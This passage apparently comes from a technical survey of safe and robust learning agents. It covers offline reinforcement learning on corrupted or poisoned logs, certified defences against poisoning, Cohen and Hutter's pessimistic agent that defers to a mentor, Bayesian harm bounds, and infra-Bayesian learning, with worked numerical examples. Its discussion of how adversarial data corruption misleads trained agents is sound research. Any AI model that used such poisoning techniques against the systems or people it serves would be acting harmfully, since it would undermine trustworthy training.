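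In Ye and colleagues' bound, corruption adds a loss of order ζ/(nC), where C measures how well the log covers the environment. In linear MDPs this becomes dζ/n, and they prove a matching lower bound. If a fixed share ε of the data is grossly changed, the added loss is of order dε, without the square root. However, this rate assumes that the log covers every direction well, and under that assumption the bound for Zhang and colleagues' method is also linear in ε.

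The theory requires ζ to be known, but Ye and colleagues tune α in their experiments. They also suggest a default α, supported by results for online learning, that tolerates ζ up to about √n. For 10,000 records, √n is 100, which is a fifth of the damage to the machine's log.

### More features than records

All these bounds grow with d, so they are not useful when there are more features than records. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) study the case where only s of the d features matter, nobody knows which, and the adversary alters a fraction ε of whole runs.

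Penalizing each state-action pair works badly here if the log covers only one good policy. Because the relevant features are unknown, a safe penalty has to allow for the worst subset of features at each pair separately, and the total penalty is far larger than any single subset would justify. The method can't avoid these separate worst cases because it chooses its policy after computing the values, and so favors any pair whose value is too high.

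Tran and colleagues use an actor-critic method, which fixes a policy and then finds a pessimistic value for it at the starting state only. With enough data, the loss is of order H³√(κsε), where κ measures how well the logged data covers the best policy. The loss depends only logarithmically on the number of features. This bound relies on a regression routine that is intractable in general. A faster routine gives H³√(κs) × ε^(1/4), so halving the loss requires cutting the corruption level ε sixteenfold instead of fourfold. The critic must still solve an optimization problem that limits the number of nonzero weights, for which no polynomial-time method is known.

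Proving any bound in this setting is an achievement, but this one is too loose to be very reassuring about real logged data. With ten steps and κs = 10, H³√(κsε) is below the maximum return of 10 only if ε is under one in 100,000, before counting constants.

### Scores on corrupted benchmarks

The experiments use much heavier corruption than the theory can handle. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted the observations, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of the records for three simulated robots. Random corruption usually added noise of up to one standard deviation, and adversarial corruption usually made the changes that were most harmful according to a trained value function. They then ran the trained policies in the clean environment and scored them on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and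 100 matches an expert.

| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption | Loss from clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (copies the log) | 23.7 | 20.5 | 0.4%, 13% |
| EDAC (pessimistic ensemble) | 23.5 | 21.7 | 69%, 71% |
| MSG (pessimistic ensemble) | 17.0 | 13.7 | 62%, 70% |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 43.6 | 33.1 | 31%, 46% |
| Robust IQL (RIQL) | 60.0 | 56.2 | 17%, 22% |

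The pessimistic ensembles did worst and were already very sensitive to corruption in 10% of records. The type of corruption also mattered, as EDAC scored 100.8 on the Hopper robot with randomly corrupted actions but 0.8 with corrupted next states. Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience to how it learns a policy, which is to imitate logged actions and give more weight to those that look valuable. False next states still produce extreme regression targets, so RIQL uses the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. RIQL also normalizes observations and takes a low quantile of several value estimates.

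Ye and colleagues tested their weights by adding them to MSG. The average return over 12 corrupted datasets rose from 1,084 to 2,213.

RIQL has not outperformed IQL in every test. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, again corrupted 30% of records, but on a wider range of tasks, some with only 1% or 10% of the usual data. When states were randomly corrupted, IQL averaged 24.9 and RIQL 24.7. ADG trains one diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise) to find the corrupted records and another to repair them. The repairs raised RIQL's average to 40.2 and that of RDT, a robust sequence model and the strongest method tested, from 51.9 to 57.8. Deleting the corrupted records was often not enough, because gaps in a run also hurt learning.

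Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, changed the optimizer rather than the data, so that training favours solutions that still work well when the network's weights change slightly. With 30% adversarial corruption of observations or of several elements at once, the average score rose from 22.5 to 36.0 for IQL and from 38.2 to 40.1 for RIQL. They describe the gains as consistent, but RIQL got worse in four of the 12 comparisons, and each result is based on three training runs.

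*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tested its method, DriftQL, on datasets in which random actions replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of those collected. DriftQL did best at every level on a task with a robot arm and a cube. In a maze task, an older method, ReBRAC, was ahead at 20% and 30% corruption but not at 40%. The replacement is part of the data-collection rule, so the records may still correctly describe what the random actions did. If so, this tests the methods on poor data more than on false data.

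ADG's approach also depends on the corruption looking like noise. But in the machine's log, an altered record of a breakage is identical to the record of a genuine uneventful step, so inspecting records one at a time could not reveal it.

### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that altering up to a given number of records could not have changed the agent's action, or could not have lowered its return below a given bound. *COPA* (2022), the first for offline reinforcement learning, splits the log into parts, trains a policy on each and combines the policies, in the simplest version by majority vote. Each altered run affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 50 policies split 40 to 10, altering 14 runs can at worst make the vote 26 to 24, which leaves the majority intact. If the vote is unanimous, the limit is 24 altered runs. The largest tolerable share that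 *COPA* reports is 0.02% of 121,892 runs in the Atari game Freeway and 0.01% of 209,049 in Breakout.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. They add noise during training, so that changing r records barely shifts the probabilities of the policies that could result. If b is the largest possible return, then

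return after poisoning ≥ e^(−c) × (return with clean data − b q),

where c and q depend on the noise and grow with r. When q is negligible, c = 0.69 guarantees half the clean return.

By this method, the loss stays below 50% with 7.17% of runs poisoned in Freeway and 2.05% in Breakout, against 0.008% and 0.0075% for COPA. These percentages overstate the newer method's advantage because its logs were much smaller. They held 976 and 3,648 runs, so the poisoned shares amount to about 70 and 75 runs. COPA's 0.008% would be less than a tenth of a run in a log of 976, so it presumably refers to COPA's own log, where it is about ten runs. Counted in runs, the improvement in Freeway is about sevenfold, which is still substantial, while the percentages differ by a factor of about 900. The newer method also handles random environments and continuous actions, which COPA cannot.

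The noise lowers scores even when nobody attacks. With DQN, a standard learning algorithm, the average score in Breakout fell from 385 to 367 at the lowest noise level and 268 at the highest. The average number of poisoned runs that an action could withstand rose from 3.2 to 16.9 over the same range, compared with 6.6 for COPA at a score of 326. Certificates of this kind also depend on correct privacy accounting. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter certificates for image classifiers and points out that an earlier analysis ignored how sensitivity grows with the number of changes.

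These certificates compare the policy with the one that clean data would have produced, not with the true environment. If a clean log describes the wrong machine, the certificate protects a wrong choice from tampering. The bound on return also depends on the clean policy's return, which Liu, Cullen and colleagues estimate by playing 500 games. A designer who has only a suspect log doesn't have that policy, and one who can safely run hundreds of trials can measure the deployed policy directly.

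Certificates for single actions are easier to use because they apply to the actual log. If the log contains no more than r alterations, clean data would have led to the same action. But the designer must still know that r is at least as large as the number of alterations. Suppose the engineer divides the machine's 10,000 records among 50 policies, each of which plans with its own estimate of the breakage rate, and the adversary has spread its 500 changes evenly among them. Nearly all 50 policies estimate a rate near 0.07 and vote to run fast. The certificate correctly guarantees that about 20 altered records could not have changed the outcome, but the adversary altered 500.

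## Bayesian pessimistic agents when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian pessimistic agent rebuilds its uncertainty set after every observation. Observations tend to correct a poor prior if the true environment is among the agent's models, but otherwise they can remove from the set the model that was keeping the agent safe.

### How the agent chooses an action

Cohen and Hutter's agent applies the max-min rule to its most probable world-models, taking just enough of them to hold more than a fraction β of the total weight. Each model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history, so the world need not be an MDP. The agent also has a weighted list of models of a mentor, a person or trusted policy that it can ask to act in its place. At each step, after updating both sets of weights and finding its max-min policy, the agent decides whether to defer:

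1. It records the worst-case value of its own policy as Y.
2. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and computes X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world.
3. It defers to the mentor if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Values are multiplied by (1 − γ), so they lie between 0 and 1 and slow running is worth 0.5. With the same hypotheses as before (p = 0.02, 0.08 and 0.3, with weights 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04) and β = 0.97, Y is 0.5. If the agent is sure that the mentor would run the machine fast, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of about 11%.

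Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor picks between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

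### The theorem on unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w),

the agent never causes E for the first time, so if E ever happens, the mentor's action brings it about. Here w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is a constant that depends on E.

The proof uses an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and gives zero reward from then on.

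1. Until E happens, the truth and its twin predict the same things, so each observation multiplies their weights by the same factor. The twin's weight therefore stays at c times the truth's, where c is the ratio of their prior weights.
2. The models outside the agent's set hold less than 1 − β of the weight. If the twin holds more than that, it must be in the set.
3. While the twin is in the set, any policy that would trigger E now has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks a policy with a positive worst case or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.
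4. The agent can therefore cause E only if the truth's weight has fallen to (1 − β)/c or below.
5. One divided by the truth's weight is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. By Doob's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Reaching the level in line 4 requires k = c w/(1 − β), which gives the bound.

To see why line 5 holds, suppose the truth is p = 0.02, its only rival is p = 0.08, and each has weight 0.5. The inverse of the truth's weight is then 2. A breakage, which has probability 0.02, lowers the weight to 0.2 and raises the inverse to 5. A step without a breakage raises the weight to 0.516 and lowers the inverse to 1.94. The expected inverse after one step is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 1.94, which is again 2.

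The list must include both the true model, which line 5 requires, and its twin, which line 2 requires. Cohen and Hutter make sure the twin is included by listing every world-model that a program can run within certain time and memory limits, and by setting those limits high enough to allow a check of whether E has happened. They assume that the true model falls within the same limits. They also assume that real rewards are always above zero, so the agent can imagine a reward of zero but never receives one.

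E has to be something a program can recognize from the history and the action just chosen, such as running the machine fast for the first time. A breakdown can't be recognized this way, because it comes after the action and depends partly on chance. If E were defined as "the machine has broken", it would first occur at the action after the breakdown. The agent would hand that action to the mentor, and the theorem would hold even though the agent had already broken the machine. The theorem can protect against breakdowns only if E describes the actions that risk them. Nobody has to write this description down, but it must exist and be simple enough to compute.

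### How much the bound promises

Suppose β = 0.99 and c = 0.5. If the truth has a prior weight of 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. The agent can cause E only if the truth's weight falls to 0.02, a fifth of its starting value, which has a probability of at most one in five. If the prior weight is 0.01, the formula gives −1, which is no guarantee. The truth then starts below 0.02, so its twin may be outside the set from the first step. A 95% guarantee with this prior requires β = 0.99975.

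Cohen and Hutter reply that w matters less than it seems, because the mentor can act alone for a while and the resulting posterior can serve as the new prior. If this period ruled out every hypothesis except the truth and its twin, the truth would have weight 2/3 and the bound would be 0.97. But no observation before E can change c, the ratio of the twin's weight to the truth's. If that ratio is one in a million, β has to be within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 for a 95% guarantee, even when the agent has learned everything else about its environment.

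### Learning the wrong hypothesis

Now suppose neither of the agent's hypotheses is true. It considers only p = 0.08 and p = 0.2, with equal prior weights, but the real p is 0.12. Running the machine fast is then worth 4.81 on the original scale, and running it slowly is worth 5. With both hypotheses in its set, the agent plans for p = 0.2 and correctly runs the machine slowly.

Then it receives a log of 1,000 fast steps from machines of this type, with the expected 120 breakages. The odds in favour of 0.08 become

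(0.08/0.2)¹²⁰ × (0.92/0.8)⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 460,000 to 1.

For any ordinary β, only one model remains in the set, so taking the minimum has no effect. The agent therefore runs the machine fast, predicting 5.81 but getting 4.81.

This happens because each observation, on average, moves the log odds towards the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence from the truth. The divergence is 0.0095 for p = 0.08 and 0.0226 for p = 0.2, so the log odds in favour of p = 0.08 grow by an average of 0.013 a step. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values, which may contain more than one point. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the values with the smallest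 KL divergence.

KL divergence does not depend on which action a hypothesis recommends. The posterior settles on 0.08 whenever the true p is below about 0.132, but running fast is better only when p is below 0.111. If p is between 0.111 and about 0.132, the agent therefore learns to run fast when it should not.

More data make this failure more likely. With β = 0.99 and a true p of 0.12, the chance that only p = 0.08 remains in the set is 14% after 100 logged steps, 77% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 10,000. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes more generally that the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally does not.

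Greater pessimism only postpones the failure. On a typical log, an agent with β = 0.99 drops p = 0.2 after about 350 steps, and each additional nine in β (0.999, 0.9999 and so on) delays this by about another 177 steps. Adding the true value to the list works far better. If p = 0.12 had a prior weight of 1%, after the 1,000 steps it would be 280 times as probable as 0.08, and the agent would run the machine slowly.

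### When the posterior does not settle

If two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior need not converge, as Berk showed by example. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a fair coin and two hypotheses, one that heads has probability 0.2 and one that it has probability 0.8. Both are equally wrong, yet at any given time a Bayesian is likely to be almost certain of one of them. The same happens in the machine example when the true p is about 0.132. In roughly a third of logs with 1,000 steps, an agent with β = 0.99 would keep only the hypothesis p = 0.08 and run the machine fast, although running it slowly is better.

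Their main experiments show a worse failure, in which the posterior moves away from the hypothesis that is clearly best. In the simplest version, half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0). The others have a random x between −1 and 1 and a y that is noise around zero. The candidate models are polynomials of increasing degree, all of which assume equal noise everywhere, so none is correct. The closest is a flat line, which has substantial prior weight. Yet as data accumulated, the posterior favoured increasingly complicated curves. In a version with 50 separate predictors, the average squared error was about three times that of the best model until the sample reached 100.

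Grünwald and van Ommen trace this to the difference between single models and their average. A weighted average of many poor curves can assign the data higher probability than the best single curve does, so Bayes' rule gives the group more weight. They prove nothing about how often this happens in practice, and say that real data need further study. Good predictions by the average are no evidence that any model in the set is close to the truth. This is a problem for a pessimistic agent because the max-min rule evaluates each model separately, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent plans with the average.

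### Slowing the posterior down

The usual remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation counts for less. In the machine example, this multiplies the log odds by η. An agent with β = 0.99 would still have p = 0.2 in its set after 1,000 typical steps only if η were below 0.35, and after 10,000 steps only if η were below 0.035. Any fixed learning rate eventually gives the same result as ordinary updating.

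Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, learns η from the data. In the polynomial experiment, it set η to about 0.4 and removed most of the excess error. But it sets η far below 1 only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. The machine's posterior concentrates strongly on the wrong hypothesis, so SafeBayes probably would not help.

A learning rate works better when the posterior is centred in the right place but too narrow. Jewson explains that under misspecification, a Bayesian credible interval no longer has the coverage of a confidence interval, because its width reflects the model rather than the actual variation in estimates. In the log with hot and cool days, 1,000 steps carried as much information as 160 independent ones, so a learning rate of η = 0.16 would give the posterior for the long-run average about the right width.

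Jewson also reviews methods that replace the likelihood with another measure of fit, which can change which hypothesis is selected. The selection stays the same here if the measure treats errors in both directions alike. By total variation, 0.08 is still closer to 0.12 than 0.2 is, and it also gives the smaller error in the value of fast running. A measure that penalized optimistic errors more heavily could select 0.2, but the designer would have to choose how much heavier to make the penalty.

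### Precedent without the truth

Cohen and Hutter's theorem would not have prevented the mistake with the 1,000-step log even if the list had included the true environment, because the theorem protects only against unprecedented events and the log already contains fast running. If a mentor runs the machine fast, unaware that it gives off a toxic gas, the agent has a precedent for doing the same.

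For events that really are new, the theorem's proof fails when no hypothesis is true, because line 5 relies on the true hypothesis's weight. A simpler argument that doesn't need a true hypothesis can sometimes replace it. Suppose every model on the list has a twin with half its prior weight that makes the same predictions until E happens. Until then, each twin keeps half the weight of its original, so the twins together hold a third of the total. The originals hold only two thirds, so an agent with β = 0.99 must have at least one twin in its set. Under that twin, causing E is worth nothing, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

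The list must be rich enough to contain the twins, which a short list of breakage rates is not. The twins also need a large enough share of the weight. Suppose each of 1,000 possible events has its own set of twins with a thousandth of the originals' weight. Each set then holds 1/2,000 of the total at the start, so β has to be at least 0.9995. An agent with that setting would treat all 1,000 events as potentially ruinous, and if no model on the list is true, it might keep asking the mentor indefinitely.

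Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, develop a successor to the 2020 agent and criticize the earlier safety bound for depending on the complexity of the environment. Their agent maximizes average reward over all its models instead of assuming the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models allow rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, a new scheme can add little to the agent's reward but could reduce it greatly. With L = 1,000, an agent sure of 0.5 a step would refuse a scheme that yields 1 a step if it saw more than a 0.05% chance of getting −1,000 forever. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and at random times that become rarer.

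Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a simple event before a mentor has, and that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only a vanishing share of steps. Averaging also avoids a sharp cutoff, so an improbable model still counts if its predicted loss is large enough. But they assume that the true environment is among the models, and its prior weight appears in their bound on performance.

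Another approach does not use a list of hypotheses. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) guarantees high reward without prior knowledge of the environment, even when some mistakes are permanent. The guarantee requires the environment to be an MDP and the agent to have access to a mentor. The paper contrasts its approach with an earlier method by Vanessa Kosoy, which needs a Bayesian posterior that is intractable without strong assumptions.

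### A list of every computable world

To avoid leaving out the true environment, Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a program can approximate. This would solve the machine problem, since p = 0.12 is easy to compute. However, such a long list leaves little weight for each model. Under the standard simplicity prior, a model whose shortest program has 100 bits gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With c = 0.5, a 95% guarantee then requires β to be within about 2 × 10⁻³² of 1, and 100 bits is very short for a program that describes a real environment.

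The agent also requires too much computation to run in practice. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating it looks ahead over every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.01, the algorithm looks 44 steps ahead. With two actions, two observations and three levels of reward, it must evaluate about 3 × 10⁴⁷ sequences under each model in the set. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that might inspire practical approximations, but the theorem does not show that an approximation's smaller set of models would include the true environment.

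Even the full list of computable environments can omit the true one if the true environment contains other agents of the same kind, because an agent that plans over all computable environments is not itself computable. In game theory, a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

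*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how easily a class of strategies can fail to contain the best response to beliefs about its members. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, this is no longer true.

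Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability. The program can also query the oracle, so it could look up its own output and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. The class of programs that can use such an oracle includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself.

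In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to the original problem, and they supply one. The strategies in both papers are limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive answers converge to the right one, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is. This settles whether equally powerful agents can hold mutually consistent beliefs, but it doesn't give an engineer a list of hypotheses to use. Both papers study agents that maximize expected reward or act on a model drawn from the posterior, not max-min agents.

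A grain of truth does not ensure good behaviour either. Leike and colleagues describe "dogmatic" priors, which assign high probability to the agent receiving zero reward forever if it departs from a particular policy. In their example, two players repeatedly show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The second always shows the same side and wins a third of the time, although it could win more by switching. It never learns this because it is nearly certain that switching would be ruinous. The twins in Cohen and Hutter's proof work the same way. The beliefs that protect a pessimist from new disasters also stop it from making discoveries, which is partly why it needs a mentor.

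### Bounds on the probability of harm

An agent could also use its posterior to veto actions that are too likely to cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on the probability of harm for this purpose. When observations are independent draws from one distribution, the bound comes from the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

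For other kinds of data, the method keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all more probable ones. The harm estimate is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least the true probability of harm at every step. For example, with a prior weight of 0.1 and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.005.

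Both bounds fail in the two-hypothesis example when a breakage counts as harm and the data are the typical log. The first method switches to p = 0.08 after about 70 steps. The second, with α = 0.004, drops p = 0.2 after a little over 400. Both then put the risk of a breakage at 8% a step when it is 12%. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds need the true theory to have positive prior weight. They note that if it is missing and observations are independent, the posterior moves to the theories with the smallest KL divergence from it. This convergence doesn't restore the bound on harm.

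The method can guard against harm that doesn't appear in the data. A theory that the machine's gas is poisonous and a theory that it is harmless can predict the same log, in which case their relative weights never change. If these are the only two theories and the poison theory starts with a fiftieth of the other's weight, it stays above an α of 0.004, and the agent continues to take it into account. But this requires somebody to have thought of the poison theory or used a class broad enough to include it.

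Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated choice among ten actions, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. An unknown list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards, and the agent began with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. A guarantee with δ = 5% would need α below about 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rejected few and explosions were frequent. At high α it also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. These problems arose even though the true list was always among the candidates, so the experiment does not test what happens when it is missing.

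One open problem is to derive bounds from theories that explain only part of the data, which might remove the need for a single model that is entirely correct.

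## Agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have worked since 2020 on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which no hypothesis has to describe the whole environment. Each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. It specifies some regularities and leaves everything else unspecified. If at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true of the world, the agent gets a guarantee based on that hypothesis's worst case.

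Suppose a mechanic repairs the machine overnight, so it starts every day in working order. Running it slowly earns 0.5 a day, and running it fast earns 1, or nothing if it breaks. The chance of a breakage depends on the temperature, the operator and how hard the agent has used the machine. The pattern is too complicated for any model on the agent's list, but the chance always stays between 0.05 and 0.15. Every model with a fixed breakage probability is therefore false, but the hypothesis that the chance is at most 0.2 on any day, whatever happened before, is true. This hypothesis implies that running fast earns at least 0.8 a day on average.

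*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls a hypothesis true if, after every history and for every action, the real distribution of outcomes lies in the set that the hypothesis gives for that action. The distribution may change over time and depend on the agent's earlier actions. Several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, "at most 0.6" is also true of the machine, but it guarantees only the 0.5 from slow running.

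An agent with "at most 0.6" as its only hypothesis would run the machine slowly forever, however rarely it broke. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) shows the same behaviour in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and nothing carries over between rounds. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities afresh each round. The agent always picks the second arm, even if the first has paid more often so far. That is sensible if the mechanism may be adversarial, but if the probabilities were fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would forever earn 0.3 less per round on average than if it picked the first arm. To learn, an agent needs several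 hypotheses and a way to combine them.

### Weighted mixtures and unweighted unions

An infra-Bayesian agent applies the max-min rule to its belief set. A policy's worst-case value over that set is called its lower expectation. The agent can build the belief set in two ways.

A weighted mixture averages one member from each hypothesis, using prior weights. Its lower expectation is the weighted average of the hypotheses' worst cases. An unweighted union pools all the members, so its lower expectation is the lowest of those worst cases. If the hypotheses "at most 0.2" and "at most 0.6" have weights 0.9 and 0.1, the lower expectation of running fast is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 under the mixture, and the agent runs fast. Under the union it is 0.4, and the agent runs slowly.

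A designer can use a mixture when there are grounds for choosing weights and a union when there are none (Knightian uncertainty). The choice matters a great deal when nothing the agent does would help under one of the hypotheses, such as one that allows a flood to ruin the plant. This hypothesis adds the same amount to every policy's score in a mixture, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. In a union, it makes every policy's worst case zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

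### Branches that did not happen

The obvious way to update a credal set is to condition each member on the observation separately and then take the new worst case, but this has two faults. It ignores how well each member predicted the observation, so a member that gave it a probability of 0.01 counts as much as one that gave it 0.5. It may also lead the agent to abandon its own plan.

For example, the machine is either type X, which can run fast only on cold days, or type Y, which can run fast only on hot days. Nobody can put a probability on the type. Hot and cold days are equally likely. On a hot day the agent has to try running fast, which earns 1 if the machine is type Y and nothing if it is type X. On a cold day it can run fast or slowly, and running slowly earns 0.5 with either type.

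| Choice for a cold day | Type X | Type Y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, judged before the weather is known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow, judged before the weather is known | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fast, judged on a cold day alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, judged on a cold day alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the weather is known, the best plan is to run fast if the day is cold. If the agent stops considering what would have happened on a hot day once the day turns out cold, it switches to running slowly, because type Y now looks like the worst case. But with type Y, it would have earned 1 had the day been hot. By switching, the agent can guarantee an average of only 0.25, half of what the original plan guarantees.

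The infra-Bayesian update keeps track of that value. Each member of the belief set is a pair, which Aryal and colleagues write as (λμ, b), and it values a return f at

λ × E_μ[f] + b.

Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale that starts at 1, and b is an offset that starts at 0. After an observation, the agent does three things:

1. It keeps only the part of λμ that agrees with the observation, without scaling each member back up. A member that gave the observation a low probability therefore keeps little weight.
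2. It adds to b the expected return, under λμ, from the branches that the observation ruled out.
3. It shifts and rescales the whole set so that a certain return of 0 is worth 0 and a certain return of 1 is worth 1. This does not change the ranking of policies.

On a cold day, before the third step, a reward r is worth 0.5r under type X and 0.5r + 0.5 under type Y. The worst-case value is 0.5 for running fast and 0.25 for running slowly, as in the original plan. If every hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent combines the hypotheses using weights, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four bandit problems, and their agent made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

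The agent can be consistent over time and still be unsafe on a particular day. On the cold day, it risks earning nothing when it could have earned 0.5 for certain, because its guarantee is an average over both kinds of weather. With a rectangular set, the adversary would choose the type after seeing the weather. The agent would then plan to run slowly on cold days and keep to that plan, but it could guarantee only 0.25.

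### Learning which regularities hold

Learning theory measures an agent by its regret, the gap between a benchmark and the total reward that the agent can expect. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses a hypothesis's own worst case as the benchmark:

regret over N rounds = N × (best worst-case reward under the hypothesis) − (lowest expected total that the agent gets in any environment consistent with it).

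One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total of these trips is an unknown constant, but the split between them may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the expected total and the expected traffic on a third road, but not the split. The agent can learn the expected total even if it can never predict the split.

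Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a list of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the one with the highest worst-case value and repeats that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the list. It is therefore pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret grows as √N, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. Regret grows only as log N if, whenever the best arm under an overoptimistic hypothesis is the wrong one, the outcomes from that arm clearly contradict the hypothesis.

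These results require hypotheses written as equations, such as "the expected total is 0.6". Safety claims more often set a limit, such as "at most 0.2", and Kosoy shows that such hypotheses can be much harder to learn. In one family of problems with D dimensions, the hypotheses approach simple inequalities and regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With D = 21 this is N^0.9, so a hundred times as many rounds would reduce the average shortfall by at most 37%. The difficulty arises when there are very many arms. With only two, as in the machine example, older algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve √N regret.

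Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any problem made up of repeated rounds. Their method forecasts outcomes with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the hypothesis's set. The method chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit for long. With 1,000 hypotheses and 95% confidence, the forecasts' total squared error against any true hypothesis is at most log(40,000), or about 10.6, over any number of rounds.

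A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm whose true reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market forecasts more reward than the agent receives. The agent then chooses actions that either have low regret under the forecasts or help distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

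The method also covers robust MDPs in which the agent does not know the uncertainty set. Most earlier work on learning in robust MDPs assumes that the set is a ball and that the training data come from the kernel at its centre. Appel and Kosoy need neither assumption, because their agent learns from the real environment. Suppose there are S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, with rewards scaled so that the benchmark is at most 1 per episode. Regret is then of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

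The new bound is still large. With ten steps, 20 states and two actions, it guarantees an average regret below 0.1 per episode only after about 160 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret is an open question.

### What low regret does not prevent

On average, a low-regret agent does nearly as well as the most favourable true hypothesis on its list guarantees. Having a true hypothesis on the list is a much weaker requirement than having the exact environment there, but the hypothesis must also be informative. "Anything may happen" is always true, but for the machine it guarantees only the 0.5 a day from slow running. If the list contains only the hypotheses that the chance of a breakage is "at most 0.08" and "at most 0.2", and the real chance is 0.6, both are false and the theorems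 give no guarantee. Adding "anything may happen" would restore a guarantee of nearly 0.5 a day in the long run.

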